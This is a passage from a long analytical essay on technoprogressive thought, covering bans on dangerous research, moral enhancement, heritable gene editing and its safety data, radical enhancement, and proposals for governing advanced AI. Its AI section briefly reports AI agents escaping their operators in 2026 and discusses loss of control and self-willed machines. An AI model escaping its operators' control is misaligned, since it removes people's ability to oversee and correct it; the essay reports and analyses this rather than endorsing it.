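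Whether a partial ban reduces the risk depends on how many people ignore it and how careless they are. Suppose 1,000 open laboratories each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, which makes the total risk about 1 per cent. If a ban closes all but 50, which continue in secret and are each ten times as dangerous, the total falls to about 0.5 per cent. If 200 continued, it would rise to about 2 per cent. Verdoux was right that secret laboratories could be more dangerous than open ones, but that alone does not show that a ban would increase the total risk.

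People have also held back some technologies for a long time. Scientists have cloned many kinds of mammal, including monkeys, since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned human baby. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards creating "mirror" bacteria, called for nobody to build them. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of natural ones, which might let the bacteria escape the immune system. Nobody can say yet whether that restraint will last.

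Cloned babies and mirror bacteria are easier to give up than most technologies, since few people want them and nobody expects a military advantage from them. No one has stopped the growth of science worldwide, and Persson and Savulescu are surely right that humanity will not forget how to make nuclear weapons. But although technology as a whole may be unstoppable, people can sometimes prevent or delay a particular use of it for decades. Torres later adopted a similar view and called for a moratorium on AI research. If such delays are possible, enhancement is not the only way out of danger, and societies have some choice about what comes first.

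### Whether the argument goes in a circle

If people must control technological risk before they enhance themselves, and must enhance themselves before they can control it, they can do neither. Andersson (2014) found a similar circularity in Persson and Savulescu's proposal in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*. Some institution would have to choose the moral enhancers and supervise their use, but morally deficient people would design and staff it. If they were good enough to do this well, they would not need enhancement.

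Savulescu and Persson raised this "bootstrapping problem" themselves in 2012. They admitted that it made the project risky, but thought the situation desperate enough to justify investigating it. Owen Schaefer gave a better reply in a comment on Andersson's post. He argued that parents and teachers are morally imperfect too, so the objection would also rule out moral education. He thought that people could usually judge well and still occasionally fail catastrophically, in which case they could use their good judgement to guard against the failures. Andersson answered that education is less risky than changing people's biology. That is a good reason to be careful, but it does not show that moral enhancement is circular.

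The larger circle also depends on treating risk control and enhancement as all or nothing, when both come in degrees. People can begin enhancement before they have controlled every risk, and they can control some risks without it. Ordinary human beings eradicated smallpox and have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. They can probably manage the risks of a mild enhancement, which might then help them manage those of a stronger one.

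Gordon and Ragonese later worked out such an order in detail in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. They described the "spinning wheel of delays" that results if moral enhancement has to wait for science and science has to wait for moral enhancement, and proposed a two-stage way to end this cycle. In the first stage, only researchers working on moral enhancement would receive new cognitive enhancements, after psychological screening. Once they had produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone could volunteer for it, and only those who had done so could also receive cognitive enhancement.

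The plan avoids compulsion and gives the early benefits to people who might use them to reduce the danger. Gordon and Ragonese thought it very unlikely that a small, screened group would include someone who wanted to destroy humanity. They may be too confident, as the FBI's conclusion about the anthrax letters suggests. The second stage also requires a reliable test of whether a moral enhancer has worked, and a way to keep useful drugs from people who have not qualified for them. Governments have not stopped students from taking each other's attention drugs. If moral enhancement never works, everyone outside the first group waits indefinitely for the other enhancements.

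A more practical sequence would start from what already exists. Present institutions would have to be able to supervise each enhancement, and it would have to help people control the next danger more than it helped anyone cause harm. A drug that kept pilots and the night staff of a high-security laboratory alert could meet both conditions. A drug that doubled the speed of biological research might fail the second if anyone could buy it. Some steps need not involve enhancement, since a vaccine or an inspection treaty could also make the next step safer.

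Nobody can guarantee that the steps will always be small enough. If the only enhancement capable of controlling some future danger were just as dangerous, the circularity would then be real, and people would have to choose between stopping and taking the risk.

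## The position applied to gene editing and other human enhancement

In *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement*, a chapter written for the American left, Hughes (2009) described how technoprogressives would supervise enhancement. Independent regulators would test each technology for safety and efficacy, individuals would decide whether to use it, and a public health system would offer the worthwhile ones to everyone. These rules are harder to apply to an edited embryo than to a pill that an adult can stop taking, because the person who will carry the risk cannot consent.

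### Safety without moral approval

Hughes wanted regulation "for safety not morality". A regulator could refuse a drug because it damaged the liver or harmed a "tangible" public good, but not because its users had shallow aims or because it might somehow weaken the family. Choosing a baby's sex is safe for each couple, but in parts of Asia it has left far more boys than girls. Because that imbalance can be measured, Hughes's rule would apparently let a regulator consider it.

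He also wanted to stop using the distinction between therapy and enhancement in research funding and health insurance. Insurers would instead use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies time by quality of life, so that two years at half of full health count as one QALY. A basic public plan would cover whatever gave many QALYs per dollar, and people would pay for the rest themselves.

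Suppose a pill that slows ageing costs $1,000 a year for 30 years and adds three healthy years. The pill then costs $10,000 per QALY. A cancer drug that costs $90,000 and adds six months at 60 per cent of full health costs $300,000 per QALY. The public plan would pay for the enhancement before the therapy, which many voters would find hard to accept.

The QALY still relies on an idea of normal health. On the usual scale, full health scores 1, the maximum, so a drug that gives a healthy person a far better memory adds no QALYs unless it also prolongs life. Health economists could extend the scale, but then somebody would have to decide how much a better memory is worth, and Hughes wanted to leave that decision to individuals.

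### A stimulant for an adult

Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, and healthy people take it to stay awake and concentrate. Hughes thought the law should rank drugs by the harm they do, and took a British parliamentary committee's 2006 review as his model. Under this system, modafinil and cannabis would become easier to obtain, while methamphetamine would stay tightly controlled.

Light regulation is reasonable for modafinil because the drug leaves the body within days and most of the harm falls on the person who chose it. A few users get a dangerous skin reaction, which justifies warnings and medical advice. If half the lawyers in a firm take the drug, the others may feel they have to, but a rule against employers demanding it would deal with that better than banning the drug.

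If parents gave the same pill to a healthy ten-year-old, the child would bear the risk without having chosen it. A doctor could still stop the treatment, but a regulator would have good reason to ask for more evidence than it does for adults.

### He Jiankui's experiment

Heritable genome editing means altering embryos, eggs or sperm so that the changes pass to descendants. In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui told a summit in Hong Kong that he had edited the twin girls Lulu and Nana to resist HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein the virus uses to enter cells.

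The embryos were healthy, though their father had HIV. Clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, and He Jiankui's team did this too. The edits therefore exposed the girls to unknown risks to protect them against a disease they could avoid in other ways. The girls may not even have received that protection, since the edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and one twin seems to have kept a working copy of the gene. A Chinese court found that the team had forged ethical review documents. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, He Jiankui spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, and the court revealed that a third edited baby had been born.

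Resistance to HIV is arguably an enhancement, since most healthy people do not have it, but it also resembles the protection a vaccine gives. Hughes's approach does not require choosing between these descriptions. The experiment was wrong either way, because it offered the children little benefit, the evidence of safety was poor, and no honest public body had approved it.

The bioengineer Krishanu Saha told Scientific American that some people nevertheless took the births as a demonstration of safety, because nobody had reported problems. Three children are too few to establish safety. Even if all three are healthy, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 63 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

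### What goes wrong in edited embryos

He used CRISPR-Cas9, which cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. Early embryos repair such breaks poorly. When the Columbia University geneticist Dieter Egli tried to correct a mutation that causes blindness, the repair failed in about half the embryos, and some lost an entire chromosome. "It had absolutely catastrophic consequences," Egli told the New York Times (Zimmer, 2026).

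Other laboratories found similar damage. *CRISPR-Cas and Its Wide-Ranging Applications* describes a study of human embryos in which 8 of 25 samples had abnormalities on the targeted chromosome. According to a review, *Unintended CRISPR-Cas9 editing outcomes*, 16 per cent of cells in that study had deletions of 4,000 to at least 20,000 DNA letters. Another review, *The origin of unwanted editing byproducts in gene editing*, cites large deletions in about 57 per cent of edited mouse embryos.

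Base editing is gentler. It nicks one strand and changes a single letter. Bower, Orsi and colleagues (2026), in *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, used it to disable a gene that embryos need, in order to study early development. They reported these results from embryos that reached about six days:

- The intended edit appeared in 39 of 46 biopsies, but only 17 had it on both copies of the gene. The other 22 either had it on one copy or were mosaic, meaning that their cells differed from one another.
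- Ten of the 12 embryos had an extra "bystander" edit to a neighbouring letter. It happened to be harmless, but at another site it might not be.
- Off-target edits, which are changes elsewhere in the DNA, occurred at rates of 0.15 per cent or less at the ten sites where the team expected them.
- None of the 23 biopsies checked for missing pieces of chromosome had lost any.

The last result is encouraging, but the 23 biopsies came from only five embryos. If each embryo counts once, finding no losses in five is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 45 per cent.

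Egli's group found no large deletions or abnormal chromosome numbers when it base-edited embryos at two other sites, according to Slaughter's (2026) summary in *Article Watch, August 2026*. But the embryos developed normally only if they received the editor as a finished protein, and those given RNA instructions for making it stopped growing. Scientific American reported that most of the edited embryos were mosaic. The study appeared in Nature in September 2026, and its first author, Štěpán Jeřábek, said in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that many important safety questions remained before any clinical use.

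A clinic could not simply test each embryo and discard the faulty ones. A biopsy takes a few cells from the part that will form the placenta, and Bower and colleagues warned that these may not represent the whole embryo. If a tenth of an embryo's cells carried a dangerous deletion and were evenly mixed with the rest, a five-cell biopsy would miss them 59 per cent of the time. It is also unclear how much damage matters. Egli said in AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) that scientists know little about how an unstable genome in early development affects adult health.

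### Moratoriums and start-ups

Scientists called for restraint both before and after He Jiankui's experiment. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* records that in 2015 the organisers of the first international summit on genome editing said nobody should use heritable editing until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was a consensus in favour. In March 2019, after the twins were born, a commentary in *Nature* called for a moratorium on clinical uses and an international framework to govern them.

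In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies proposed that every country suspend heritable editing for ten years. One of the three, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025), cited the lack of evidence of safety, the small number of cases where editing would be useful, and the absence of a global ethical consensus. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force. It is meant to guide national legislatures. The three organisations repeated the call that November in response to what ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) called commercial efforts to normalise the practice.

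Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics, a New York company founded by Cathy Tie, aims to prove that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to find out whether embryo editing could be made safe. Genomic Prediction, which screens embryos for fertility patients, helped fund Egli's study. The gene-editing researcher Alexis Komor called that study "a gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements". Egli disagreed, telling Scientific American that the toxicity his team had found could not be justified without a medical need.

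Companies are right to want to test safety before selling anything, but a firm that will have no product if the results are bad should not be the one to judge them. In the United States no public body can easily take its place, because since 2015 Congress has used budget legislation to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from reviewing proposals to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A technoprogressive could consistently want Congress to let the FDA review such proposals and the FDA to reject all the current ones.

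A fixed ten-year moratorium also fits the technoprogressive position imperfectly, because it would end in 2035 whether or not anyone had solved mosaicism. A moratorium that ended when researchers met published standards would fit better, as long as the standards did not require a global ethical consensus, which may never exist.

### What a technoprogressive would ask for

Hughes based rights on mental capacities rather than on being human, so on his view research on a six-day-old embryo does not violate anyone's rights. But a child born from an edited embryo would have rights and could reasonably complain about a mistake. Parents who consent to surgery for a child too young to decide are expected to act for the child's benefit, and the same test can apply to editing.

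Few couples today need embryo editing to avoid passing on a genetic disease. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive disease gene, about three-quarters of their embryos will be free of the disease, and a clinic can select one of those without editing. Editing has a clearer advantage when both parents have the disease, because all their embryos will inherit it. Even in those cases, treatment after birth may become a better option. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia used base editing to treat a baby with a life-threatening liver disorder, and his descendants will not inherit the change.

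A child whose genes are edited for enhancement would have been healthy anyway, and so has more to lose if the edit goes wrong. One of the genes in Egli's study regulates cholesterol. Disabling it in an embryo might prevent a heart attack 60 years later, but an adult can take cholesterol-lowering drugs, and companies have begun testing a one-time edit of the same gene in adults' livers. Waiting until adulthood has very little downside and lets the person decide.

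The evidence a regulator would need is also hard to obtain ethically. To show that the rate of serious harm was below 1 in 100, about 300 edited children would have to grow up without such harm. A technoprogressive should therefore insist that the first trials involve only children who would otherwise have a grave disease, that a public body approve each trial, and that researchers offer decades of follow-up, which the children could refuse as adults. So few couples qualify that gathering the evidence might take a generation.

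A bioconservative might still object. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum* supports a moratorium but expects careful deliberation to lead to a permanent ban. Hughes, who classed the centre as left-wing bioconservative, thought good regulation and universal health care would answer worries about safety and fairness, and that any remaining opposition came from hostility to the Enlightenment. This last claim overlooks objections made in the name of individual freedom, such as the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's argument that parents who design a child gain a kind of power over it that the child can never undo.

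A libertarian transhumanist would leave decisions about gene editing to parents and let injured children sue. Nobody needs a licence to conceive at 42, when the chance of Down's syndrome is roughly 1 in 60, so it may seem unfair to require one for an edit with a smaller risk. But the state already regulates people who sell risky products to parents, including car seats and baby milk, without regulating parenthood. The usual libertarian argument that people should control their own bodies also does not cover changes to someone else's body.

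An unnoticed error in heritable editing would persist across generations but would not multiply like a plague. An edited person with the change on both copies of a gene would pass one copy to every child. If everyone had two children, there would be two carriers in the next generation and about two in each generation after that. Descendants could also use embryo screening to avoid passing the error on. The case for strict control therefore rests on harm to particular children, not on the risk of human extinction.

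| Enhancement | Can the user undo it? | Who bears most of the harm? | Reasonable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil for an adult | Yes, within days | The user | Ordinary drug trials and clear warnings |
| Removable memory implant for an adult | Mostly | The user | Longer trials, a register and free removal |
| Modafinil for a healthy child | Mostly | A child who did not choose it | Strong evidence of benefit to the child |
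| Heritable edit to enhance a healthy embryo | No | The child and some descendants | A ban until editing for grave disease has a long safety record |
| Free-roaming replicator | No | Everyone | Proven safeguards before anyone builds one |

### Radical enhancement in small steps

The philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement, which takes people to or just beyond present human limits, but opposes radical enhancement, which takes people far beyond them. Agar fears that radically enhanced people would lose interest in their former lives so completely that their old selves would in effect die. They might also claim a higher moral status than everyone else, and their science and sport might mean nothing to ordinary people.

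In *Weak transhumanism* (2023), the philosopher Cian Brennan accepted most of this and proposed a way round it. Each generation would receive only a moderate enhancement, see how it turned out, and vote on whether to continue. If each step improved some ability by 20 per cent, ten steps would multiply it about sixfold, without anyone experiencing a radical change. If at some point only a radical step were available, people would have to stop.

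This is close to the technoprogressive preference for going as fast as is safe, and it follows Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes small. It is also very slow, since ten steps at one per generation would take about 250 years. Brennan conceded that most transhumanists would find this disappointing because they would not live to benefit.

The proposal has a more serious problem with consent. A child born in the ninth generation would start with none of the earlier enhancements, and giving all of them to an adult at once would be the radical change that Agar fears. Brennan therefore required that some enhancements take place before birth or in infancy, when a child has no settled identity to lose but also cannot consent. Each step would have to meet the strict conditions that apply to embryos, even if the improvement were modest.

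A series of steps can also be unsafe even if each step seems safe on its own. If each of 20 steps had a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one would be 18 per cent. Keeping the total to 1 per cent would require a risk of no more than about 0.05 per cent per step. Some dangers would come from the cumulative change rather than from any single step. For example, if each generation were only slightly better at designing viruses than its parents, one person might eventually be able to do what once took a national laboratory.

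Brennan discussed the possibility of such tipping points and thought that long pauses and the option to withdraw would keep the risk low. The pauses would help scientists notice trouble, but withdrawing would be harder than he suggested. People who grew up with enhanced abilities would create schools, jobs and machines that required those abilities, and no country would want to stop while its rivals continued. Regulators would do better to compare each proposed step with the starting point as well as with the previous generation, and to set a limit on the total risk in advance.

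### Strict tests and faster approval

The 2014 Declaration calls for both strict regulation and faster approval. Hughes's earlier chapter similarly combines independent safety testing with public programmes to speed up research on ageing and the brain.

Regulators can speed up drug development without lowering their standards by removing delays that produce no evidence. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and typical review times roughly halved over the next decade. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline later had more safety problems. The FDA also does not treat ageing itself as a disease, so a company with a drug that slows ageing has to test it against particular illnesses. Changing this rule could speed up research without weakening any trial.

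The demands conflict when faster approval means less evidence, and then it matters who takes the risk. AIDS activists in the late 1980s persuaded the FDA to release drugs earlier on weaker evidence. The patients were dying adults who wanted to take the chance. Around 1960, companies sold thalidomide in dozens of countries, and it harmed more than 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The United States largely escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data. A technoprogressive can consistently support early access for dying volunteers and insist on more evidence for interventions on embryos. A healthy adult who wants an enhancement falls somewhere between these cases, and has less to gain from speed than a dying patient does.

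People with enough money can also avoid strict national rules by travelling. When Italy restricted fertility treatment in 2004, women who could afford it went elsewhere in Europe, and Hughes concluded that national bans on enhancement punish only the poor. The safety rules he supported have the same weakness, since a wealthy couple refused an edited embryo in Boston could look for a clinic in a country without a regulator. Governments can reduce such travel by extending the law to what their residents do abroad, as Britain has done for female genital mutilation. That would be justified to protect a future child, but hard to justify for an adult who flew abroad for an unapproved implant.

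### Whether access has to come first

*Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* observes that writers on the ethics of heritable editing regularly ask whether it will deepen inequality or broaden access to health. Hughes, like Bostrom, wanted wide access, but he did not want anyone to have to wait for it before using the technology. He pointed out that progressives had never tried to ban expensive HIV drugs and had worked to make them available to everyone who needed them.

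The HIV example supports his position for most medicines. Effective drug combinations reached rich countries in 1996 at more than $10,000 a year, and millions of Africans died before cheap versions arrived. The delay was a terrible failure, but withholding the drugs from Americans in the meantime would not have saved anyone in Africa.

Enhancements can differ from HIV drugs in two ways that make unequal access dangerous in itself. First, some benefit people only by giving them an advantage over others. If rich students take a drug that raises their exam scores, poorer students lose university places, whereas nobody is worse off because a neighbour avoids a heart attack. Second, some have to be given at a particular time. A public health service can later offer a pill to people who missed it at first, but it cannot edit the embryo from which a 20-year-old grew. A heritable edit that gave a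 large competitive advantage would have both features, and its effects would pass to the next generation along with the family's money.

A government should decide how it will provide access to an enhancement of that kind before it approves the first sale. Requiring that everyone have access on the first day would be too strict. Embryo editing depends on in vitro fertilisation, which accounts for at most about one in a hundred births worldwide, so universal provision would mean changing how nearly everyone has children. A more realistic condition would be to guarantee public funding for any family that wants the edit, and to limit private sales until the public service can offer it.

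Governments do not yet need a scheme to prevent a genetic upper class. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and researchers still struggle to change one letter of DNA in every cell of an embryo. A government that spent heavily on such a scheme now would be making the mistake that Nordmann described. It could do more about unequal access by paying for existing embryo screening, which many families with serious inherited diseases cannot afford.

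## What technoprogressives say about advanced AI

Technoprogressives were slow to treat advanced AI as a central danger. In his 2007 paper on apocalyptic technologies, Hughes treated self-willed machine intelligence (AI that pursues its own aims) as a real but speculative threat that he thought governments could address with monitoring and failsafes. By September 2026 he was listing AI existential risks among the main political problems of the time. A month later he argued that democracies should decide whether self-willed machines come into being.

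### From speculative danger to political problem

The change was gradual. Hughes wrote in 2009 that he was pleased many transhumanists had begun to work on policies against technologies of mass destruction, and he thought this work had weakened the movement's anti-statist right. The passage, which Carrico reproduced in *james hughes flogs for robot cult*, mentions AI mainly as something that a "millennialist" subculture hoped for or dreaded.

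By early 2025 AI had its own place in the programme. IEET's agenda for the period after the American election called the European Union's AI rules a good start and proposed experiments with public ownership or utility regulation of the most powerful models. It also cited AI risk, along with biological and nuclear weapons, as a reason for stronger transnational institutions. But it listed artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a "moonshot" for governments to pursue, next to reversing ageing and exploring space. A government can fund a dangerous technology and regulate it without contradiction, as many did with nuclear power, though the agenda gave no condition under which the funding should stop.

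Events in the summer of 2026 made the danger less speculative. MINT Lab's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) describes the political reaction in early August to AI models that had escaped, and reports that two OpenAI staff members promised to publish a technical postmortem. Hughes and Matteo MacDermant, who had worked with him on the IEET's policy agenda that summer, then recorded a discussion called "Technoprogressives and Rogue AI". In the institute's October newsletter, Hughes described its subject as the "summer of AI agent break-outs" and what they implied for the timing of job losses and for making AI "more of a public utility". These are odd lessons to draw first from a break-out, since a system that escapes its operators is a problem whether it is publicly or privately owned.

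### The Technoprogressive Stack

The London address of September 2026 is mostly about ownership. Hughes argued that some Silicon Valley billionaires, including Thiel, Andreessen and Musk, see democracy as an obstacle and want to replace it with private rule through surveillance and algorithms. He thought the left had made this easier by turning against technology after the Second World War, which gave its opponents "an ideological monopoly over hope". He proposed the usual technoprogressive alternative of democratic control and shared benefits, arguing that scientific knowledge is the product of centuries of collective labour.

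The programme is the "Technoprogressive Stack", a pyramid of four tiers that "builds sequentially" from computing infrastructure at the bottom to individual self-determination at the top. In the newsletter, Hughes summed up the agenda as four policies and the fight against technofascism. The four policies are probably the pyramid's tiers, because their order matches.

| Probable tier, from the bottom | What it involves |
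|---|---|
| AGI as a public utility | Public ownership or close regulation of the most powerful AI, with access for everyone |
| Universal basic income | A payment that starts small and grows as automation removes jobs |
| Longevity Dividend | Public money for therapies that slow or reverse ageing, which would also cut the cost of an ageing population |
| Bodily autonomy | The right to modify one's own body and to make one's own reproductive choices |

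Enhancement is at the top of this pyramid, so the Stack makes it depend on political control and a secure income, but none of the four policies is specifically about preventing a catastrophe. By "sequentially", Hughes probably meant that the upper tiers will benefit only a few people if the lower ones are missing. He can hardly have meant that research on ageing must wait until everyone has a basic income, since he has always opposed that kind of waiting. On either reading, making AI safe depends almost entirely on the bottom tier.

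### Whether a public utility would be safe

"Public utility" can mean several things. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, quotes a definition that combines two of them: utility-style regulation, and publicly owned and operated cloud computing, data and model development. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares the largest AI models to electricity infrastructure. Both are very expensive to build but much cheaper to extend to one more customer, which favours a few large suppliers. A regulator can then control their prices and require them to serve everyone. A third option is to nationalise existing companies. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that if the two companies fail financially, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control.

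The duty to serve everyone works well for electricity, which seldom helps a customer kill thousands of people, but it is riskier for AI. Jacobin's own article quotes OpenAI's warning in April 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. In a talk in spring 2026, Hughes proposed "universal basic compute", which would give everyone access to AI. Such a scheme would need limits on what people could do with their share. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) recommends tiers of access, with stricter conditions for the most dangerous capabilities. A technoprogressive could accept this arrangement, which resembles the way pharmacies serve the whole public but restrict who can buy morphine.

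Public ownership also does little to prevent engineering mistakes. In 2014 a manager appointed by the state of Michigan moved the city of Flint's publicly owned water system to a cheaper source without proper treatment against corrosion. Lead from old pipes got into the water, and officials dismissed residents' complaints for more than a year. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was also state-owned. *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously*, an essay aimed at left-wing organisers, says that AI might turn out hostile because of a technical failure or a political failure to stop an arms race. Nationalisation could help with the arms race, but engineers would still need to work out how to build a machine that reliably does what people want.

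A public AI utility could still make caution easier. A public laboratory can delay a system for two years without losing investors, and can share safety research with other laboratories. But a laboratory that a government sees as its main weapon against China would face a different and perhaps stronger pressure. The United States had this problem with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated for safety until Congress split the two jobs in the mid-1970s. A public AI utility would need an inspector from a separate body with the power to shut it down.

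The objection about power is more serious. The Bulletin article argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier of AI but not at centralisation, so a democracy that concentrates its AI infrastructure is competing on an authoritarian state's terms. *Anti-Social Labor and The Fight for Technoprogressive Futures* (MacDermant, 2026) makes a related argument about capitalists, that technology owners dream of escaping their dependence on other people's labour, which is the real source of their power. A government with obedient machines could escape that dependence too. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate, but a state that owned the only superintelligence might need very few of them.

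Several regulated suppliers, some public and some private, would therefore carry less risk of tyranny than one state laboratory. They would also be harder to stop, because each would fear that the others would continue if it stopped. Calling the system democratic doesn't remove this trade-off, but technoprogressives can reduce it by applying the same safety limits to every supplier and giving a body that runs no AI of its own the power to enforce them.

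Hughes's proposals for using AI in government make the problem harder. In his spring talk, he recommended accepting government by algorithm because algorithms are "more fixable than biased human institutions". This is plausible for a simple formula that decides who gets housing benefit, since anyone can check it and change a number, but much less so for systems that Hughes, by October, was calling opaque even to their creators.

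### David Wood and the power to halt

David Wood, who chairs London Futurists and sits on the IEET's board, has given more attention to the dangers of the technology itself. His book *The Singularity Principles* (2022) proposes 21 rules for managing powerful technologies, including clear accountability, designs that outsiders can verify, and human oversight. One rule is to halt development if people do not follow the others. This rule comes much closer than the Stack does to making the control of risk a condition of progress.

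Wood shares Hughes's wider aims. On an event page for one of his earlier programmes, London Futurists listed a new social contract for a world in which far fewer people earn money by working, a scorecard to replace gross domestic product, and a "technoprogressive dividend" from investments that correct inherited flaws in human bodies, minds and social relations. He therefore wants both enhancement and the power to stop. He has acknowledged that nobody has a trusted answer to who should hold that power, since politicians, experts, markets and public opinion have all lost credibility. A rule to halt is useful only if some institution can enforce it on a company or an army that wants to continue.

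### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Hughes found a different argument for restricting AI in the work of an old opponent. In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar argued against Kurzweil, Bostrom, Hughes and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey. The main argument has six steps:

1. What a being has reason to value depends partly on what kind of being it is. Agar calls this species-relativism.
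2. Radical enhancement would take people so far beyond human abilities that they would become another kind of being.
3. Human beings therefore have no good reason to want the experiences and abilities that radical enhancement would bring.
4. Radically enhanced beings would come to see their interests as separate from those of ordinary people.
5. Ordinary people could not understand such beings well enough to check or resist them, and would lose control of their own lives even if the beings meant well.
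6. Nobody has a duty to create beings who will replace or rule them, so societies should prevent it.

The first three steps are open to doubt. Bostrom would say that people may have reason to want a life they can't yet imagine, and children grow up to value things they could not have understood at five. The fourth step is a prediction, and its "would" is too strong. The fifth is the best part of the argument because it needs no theory of value. A person who cannot tell whether a ruler's reasons are good cannot consent or object to that rule, whether or not the ruler used to be human.

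### Hughes's reply

Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, called Agar's argument a weak case against enhancing human beings gradually and democratically but a strong case against creating "completely alien machine minds". People have already adopted glasses, vaccines, cochlear implants and antidepressants, and none of these produced a new species with interests of its own. A woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia and then a gene therapy against ageing "is still someone's daughter", and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Enhancement reaches people one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate, whereas superintelligent machines, Hughes wrote, are arriving all at once, in the service of profit.

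Hughes therefore wants a "conservative immigration policy" for machines. The democratic state would decide whether and how self-willed AI emerges, study each new kind of mind, and extend its legal status as it earns trust, possibly as far as personhood. Hughes expected an elephant with enhanced intelligence to fit into human society more easily than most machines, because the range of possible machine minds is much wider than the range evolution has produced in mammals.

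Hughes also criticized the "AI successionists", who think that machines will inevitably replace humanity and that people should welcome this. Their view is not entirely obscure. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) quotes an October post in which Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system). Many readers took this to mean that machines should replace people. Hughes and Torres both oppose successionism, although Torres's critique of transhumanism also applies to most of what Hughes believes.

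Agar had already answered part of the reply in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, using the example of dementia. People want to prevent dementia even when it comes on slowly, because the end state is bad. Likewise, a slow route to an alien overclass would still lead to one. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks slowness alone is enough. Hughes also needs to claim that slowness lets people see where they are going and stop. That is true of dementia research, where doctors can watch a decline and try to treat it, and of enhancement, as long as somebody keeps comparing each step with the starting point.

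Hughes weakened his distinction by adding that the dangerous posthumans are already here and are billionaires. The comparison is imperfect, because voters can tax billionaires and billionaires grow old. If it shows anything, it shows that his real objection is to power that nobody can check, which humans can also have. He had earlier predicted, in *Beyond the Human Race and Human Racism*, that unmodified people would divide the world by who supports wide access to technology rather than into humans and posthumans.

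### Merged and uploaded minds

The hard cases are people who become partly or wholly machine. Hughes expected many more of them and mentioned that researchers already grow human brain tissue on silicon chips. He also called the boundary between human and posthuman arbitrary, so he can't use it to settle these cases. His contrast relies instead mainly on how minds come about, whether they share human needs, and whether other people can understand them.

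| Mind | Does it arrive one at a time? | Does it share human needs and limits? | Can other people understand and check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a memory implant | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Person who does most of their thinking with a built-in AI | The person does, but one update can change every user | Yes, as long as the body matters | No better than they understand the AI |
| Uploaded human mind | No, if anyone can copy it | It has human memories but need not age or die | Perhaps at first |
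| Superintelligence built from scratch | No | Nobody has reason to assume so | Not with present methods |

If a million people had implants running the same company's AI, an overnight change to the model might change how they all think, even if each had chosen the implant and had a medical check first. Regulating the surgery would not control this. The regulator would have to treat each update as a new intervention, and regulate the model as strictly as an AI running in a data centre.

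An uploaded mind is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. Nobody can make one, but it is the clearest case in which Hughes's distinction fails. The upload might begin as someone's daughter, with all her loyalties. If the number of copies doubled every week, they would outnumber living humans after 33 weeks. If they ran a thousand times faster than a brain, each would have 4,000 years to think between elections held four years apart. Giving every copy an equal vote would end democracy as other people know it, but denying them all the vote would exclude someone who was recently a citizen.

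Agar had a separate objection to uploading, based on the philosopher John Searle's view that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. If Searle is right, a person who destroys their brain to become an upload dies and leaves behind an imitation. If he is wrong, the person gains something, but may gain nearly as much from biological treatments. Agar concluded that it would be irrational to take that risk. His argument gives a person tempted to upload a reason not to, but it doesn't protect other people from someone who uploads anyway.

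The distinction is sound for enhancements that exist or are likely soon, but it fails for the ones transhumanists talk about most. Hughes could keep his conclusion if regulation were based on a mind's properties instead of its origin: whether it can copy itself, how fast it runs, whether anyone can correct it, and how many minds one company can change at once. How many restrictions a merged human faced would then depend on the design.

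### Is this a moratorium by another name?

Hughes rejected bans on dual-use technologies in 2007 because he thought they would not work. But a policy that lets the state decide whether self-willed AI emerges must allow a decision to prevent it, at least for now, which would be relinquishment of that one product.

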